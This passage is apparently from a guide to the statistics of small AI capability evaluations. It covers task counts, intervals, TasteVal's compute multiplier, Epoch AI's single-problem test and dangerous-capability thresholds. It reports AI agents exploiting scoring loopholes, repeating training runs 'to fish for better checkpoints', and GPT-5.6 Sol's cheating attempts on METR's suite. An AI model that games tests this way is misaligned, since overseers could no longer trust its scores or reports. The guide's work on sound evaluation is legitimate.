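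A METR researcher estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. This is close to the 299 consecutive passes needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. If each band covered a doubling of human time, the range from one minute to 16 hours would need ten bands and 3,000 tasks, 13 times the 228 in METR's whole suite. The tasks would have to be varied enough to include the unusual problems that cause a model to fail in real use.

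The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of the tasks in every band were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model it tested.

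## Matching the claim to the evidence when designing or reading an evaluation

A score of 21 out of 30 is enough to show that a model passes most tasks of a given kind, but not that it is better than a rival that passed 17. Whether a suite is large enough therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | What 30 tasks can deliver | What threatens it most |
|---|---|---|
| It can do this at least once | Proof for that task, from one verified success | A false pass, such as a loophole or a leaked answer |
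| It usually does this | A pass rate above 50%, from 21 passes or more | Tasks that are easier or tidier than the real work |
| It is better than that model | A significant lead, from six tasks or more | Low power, or tasks screened by one model's failures |
| It is below a danger threshold | An upper limit of about 10%, from no passes at all | A weak set-up that hides what the model can do |
| Progress is speeding up | Evidence of very large changes only | A floor, a ceiling or the choice of scale |

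A few dozen tasks can support only modest claims of reliability. Even passing all 30 tasks in a suite supports only a pass rate above about 90%, which is too low for work where one failure in 20 would be serious.

A claim that progress is accelerating is harder still to support, because it compares two gains. Suppose an evaluator tests three models released a year apart. Progress has sped up if the second gain is larger than the first. If each score has an independent error of 5 points, the difference between the gains has an error of √6 × 5, or about 12 points, because the middle model's score counts twice. The second gain would have to exceed the first by 24 points to be significant. More models help, but only if the same suite can measure all of them. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but said the main limit on its analysis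 was the shortage of suites that cover enough generations of models.

### One success and many failures

One valid success proves that a model can do a task, even if many earlier runs failed. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or clearer instructions.

The success must be sound, however. When Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from scratch, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the company had not defined what counted as human intervention. Google had also repeated the task after an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, and outsiders could not tell whether it had tuned the scaffold to this one project.

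The most surprising successes need the closest checks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI agents to problems in AI research, each the best of three attempts. After manual review, only three still counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a valid new approach.

An evaluation's set-up can cause it to understate a model's ability. On *TasteVal*, a test of research skill, the measured efficiency of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times that of the best human experts at low reasoning effort, 0.97 times at medium effort and 1.29 times at maximum effort. An evaluator who tried only the low setting would have concluded that the model was well short of the experts. For this reason, OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound, though the bound holds only for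 the scaffold and tools that the evaluator tried.

### TasteVal: eight tasks and the best of a few experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested only describes experiments, and a second AI agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task.

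The main result is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

The model is compared with the best expert attempt on each task. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that is the best of three attempts on average. If the three experts were picked at random from a larger pool of similar experts, their best attempt would on average beat about three quarters of all attempts from that pool. The test is harder for the model because its figure is an average over six runs per task. If experts' efficiency typically varies by a factor of 2 either way, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient as a typical expert.

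Other features could favour the model. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, although many researchers now would. They were also less practised at writing for the coding agent. An automatic check rejected between five and six of their proposals per run, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so they probably had little effect on the multiplier.

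The calculation can also exaggerate differences when final scores are unequal, because it counts the weaker run's whole budget even if that run stopped improving early. Suppose an expert with a 40-hour budget stops improving after 10 hours, and a model slightly beats the expert's score after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2, even though the expert reached nearly the same score sooner. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the best experts', measured from a naive starting solution. The 2.3 figure therefore describes how much computing the model saves, not how much better its results are.

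The figure is also an indirect comparison with the experts. Once a model has passed the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human units using other models that they could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks.

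The interval's lower limit is close to 1, and the interval is based on only seven tasks because Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it with a bootstrap that redraws tasks and then runs, which gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only seven tasks. If the logarithms of the task results are roughly normal, a correction with the t-distribution widens the interval to about 0.9 to 5.7. That range includes 1, so Opus 5.5 may only have matched the best experts.

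Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's figure, because the choice of tasks shifts all the models' figures together. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. This break in the trend held up in nearly all their checks. But in the same runs, the quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break.

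Both trends can hold at once. Research on a fixed problem usually yields less and less per hour, so a slightly better approach can save many hours. If an expert's last 20 hours, half the total, improved the result by only 5%, a model that is 5% better throughout would reach the expert's final score in half the time. Progress in saving computing time has therefore sped up on these tasks, while progress in the quality of results may not have. A reader asking whether AI research is accelerating has to decide which kind of progress matters.

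### One research problem

Epoch AI's test is harder and consists of a single problem. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The new method had to perform as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

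On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that its repeats were a way "to fish for better checkpoints".

One problem is almost worthless for estimating how often models can match human inventions. A model that could match 95% of such papers would still fail on a randomly chosen one 5% of the time, so the upper confidence limit on its success rate after a single failure is 95%. One task is also not enough to estimate task sampling error. Epoch AI itself has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, and this problem involves only some of them.

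The failure is more informative about the stronger claim that AI can already do all of AI research without help, because one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. Owen and Bye answer "not yet" to that claim, and the evidence supports that answer as long as the set-up was fair. In a second experiment, newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match its results. This makes a weak set-up a less likely explanation for part of the failure, and it shows that carrying out the idea was difficult as well as having it.

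The problem was also demanding, because Epoch AI picked a human method that had already succeeded. Many researchers with the same budget would presumably have invented nothing comparable. To learn whether models are worse than researchers, the evaluator would have to give several researchers the same problem and the same 3,000 hours.

A single problem can still prove that a behaviour occurs. One verified case of the repeated runs or misleading write-ups is enough to show that people must check such reports. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* takes a similar approach with two case studies. It argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

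### A small suite and a capability threshold

Some developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. One such level in Anthropic's policy covers models that can automate AI research. In 2026 the company tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small suite of automatically scored research tasks, one of which was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), the model beat the best human performance on every task.

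| Model | Best speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times |

Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not reached the threshold. It reasoned that the model could not yet replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, and that its faster-than-expected progress came from advances by human researchers. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

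Failing the suite's simple research tasks would have been good evidence that the model couldn't automate the whole job. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that it could, because the job also includes choosing problems and judging unclear results. Once the model had passed everything, the suite no longer helped with the decision, which came to depend on staff judgement. The speed-ups are also maximums, which luck affects strongly, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 despite coming out later.

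Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a similar case. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the use of simulated people was already a limitation before the test was run. If a low score would have counted as reassurance, treating a high score as inconclusive means that the test could clear a model but never count against it.

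Google reduces this problem by setting an *alert threshold* below the level that matters, so that crossing it gives early warning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an earlier decision in which Google used eight challenges to measure four skills needed for cyberattacks, including reconnaissance and tool development. The model crossed the alert threshold but not the full one. Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Eight tasks are enough for a warning but far too few to conclude that a model lacks these skills, since a model that failed all eight could still have a true pass rate of 31%.

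Sometimes an evaluation produces no reliable measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. R&D World reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but the horizon alone could not have supported that conclusion.

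### Fixing the claim and the decision rule

A designer should first write down the claim, the result that would support it and the action that would follow. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose the most convenient interpretation after seeing the scores.

For a danger threshold, the rule might be to investigate further if a model passes three or more of 30 tasks. Under the binomial distribution, this rule would miss a model with a true pass rate of 20% about 4% of the time and flag one with a true pass rate of 5% about 19% of the time. If a 4% miss rate is too high, the designer can require only two passes, which cuts the miss rate to about 1% but causes more false alarms. If the rule has to exclude pass rates well below 10%, the formula for ruling out a pass rate gives the number of tasks needed.

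The rule also needs to cover refusals, cheating, crashed runs and a model that passes everything. Each of these happened in the cases above, and how the evaluators chose to handle it affected the result.

### Spreading difficulty

Designers rarely know in advance how strong the models will be, so a reasonable starting point for a suite of 30 tasks is ten at the models' expected level, ten easier and ten harder.

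The easier tasks also test the set-up. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten easy tasks would fail three or more only about 1% of the time. If it fails that many, the evaluator should look for a faulty tool or a time limit that is too short before concluding anything from its failures on the hard tasks.

The harder tasks determine how long the suite will stay useful. If the longest tasks are four times as long as the best model's time horizon, the horizon would reach them after two doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that would take under nine months. Writing and timing those tasks could take a good part of that period.

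Tasks with a continuous score can stay useful for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve, and most have no ceiling except a theoretical limit in the data.

### Partial scores and their costs

Partial scores can distinguish between models that rarely complete a task. Suppose one model passes one of 30 hard tasks and another passes three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If graders mark each attempt out of 100, the models might average 40 and 55. If the per-task differences in score have a standard deviation of 25 points, the paired standard error is 4.6 points, and the 15-point lead is more than three times that.

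But a partial score may be a poor guide to how often a model completes a whole task. On one legal test, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the marking criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.9% of the tasks, according to a forum summary of Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card*. If criteria were independent and equally hard, about 21 criteria per task would produce that gap. The lower figure will matter more to a lawyer who has to find what the model missed in about five out of six documents.

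Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

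Marking schemes also involve arbitrary choices, such as how much a correct method is worth when the answer is wrong, and a different weighting can reverse a close ranking. Points for easy criteria, such as a clear layout, can make up for a false conclusion. Even a single continuous measure needs interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol's 35%, for example, became 15% when Owen and Bye allowed for training time.

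Splitting a task into subtasks also gives away part of the solution. A model that completes five steps when told what they are may be unable to plan them itself. Subtasks therefore measure a narrower ability than the full task does, but they are useful for finding where a model gets stuck.

Partial scores are easiest to defend when every increase is useful by itself. A language model that predicts text slightly better is slightly more useful, so a continuous score suits many of TasteVal's tasks. But half a working password attack or half a mathematical proof may be useless. A designer can check a marking scheme on easier tasks, where some attempts succeed, by testing whether models with higher partial scores also finish more often. Even if the scheme is valid, the designer should publish the full pass rate next to the partial score. Partial scores suit comparisons, trends and early warnings,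 but full passes are needed to claim that a model can complete the work or usually does.

### Unseen tasks and retirement

Tasks lose their value when models learn the answers. This happened to Epoch AI's problem between building the test and publishing the results, as newer models trained on the human paper came out. Jaffe and Sherburn keep all eight tasks secret and published only an example they had not used. But outsiders can't check a secret suite for broken tasks, so it needs an independent auditor with access to it.

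A common compromise is to publish some tasks and hold back the rest, but small private sets detect only severe leaks. Suppose a model passes 80% of 20 public tasks and 50% of ten equally hard private ones. The 30-point gap has a standard error of 18 points, so it could easily be chance.

The designer should also state in advance when a task will leave the suite. For example, the designer could retire a task once the leading models of three developers have passed it in every run, or as soon as its answer appears online. A rule based on one developer's model would put that model at the same disadvantage as failure screening does. The designer should keep some easy tasks to test the set-up and to link old scores to new ones.

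Changes to a test suite can look like changes in the models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR estimated much faster progress after it revised its suite. Evaluators therefore need to score at least a few models on both versions.

### What a report should state

- The claim, the decision rule and the date on which the evaluators fixed them.
- Where the tasks came from, how many candidates there were, and which models' failures or successes decided the selection.
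- The number of tasks, families and runs, with the results for each task.
- The interval, the method behind it, and whether it applies to these exact tasks or to others of the same kind.
- The scaffold, reasoning effort, time limits and human help, and how many other set-ups or systems the evaluators tried.
- For comparisons with people, how many attempted each task, how the evaluators recruited them, and whether the baseline is the average or the best.
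- How the scoring works, who audited it, and how the result changes if refusals, cheating and doubtful tasks count differently.
- Any tasks added, repaired or retired since the last version, with at least a few models scored on both.
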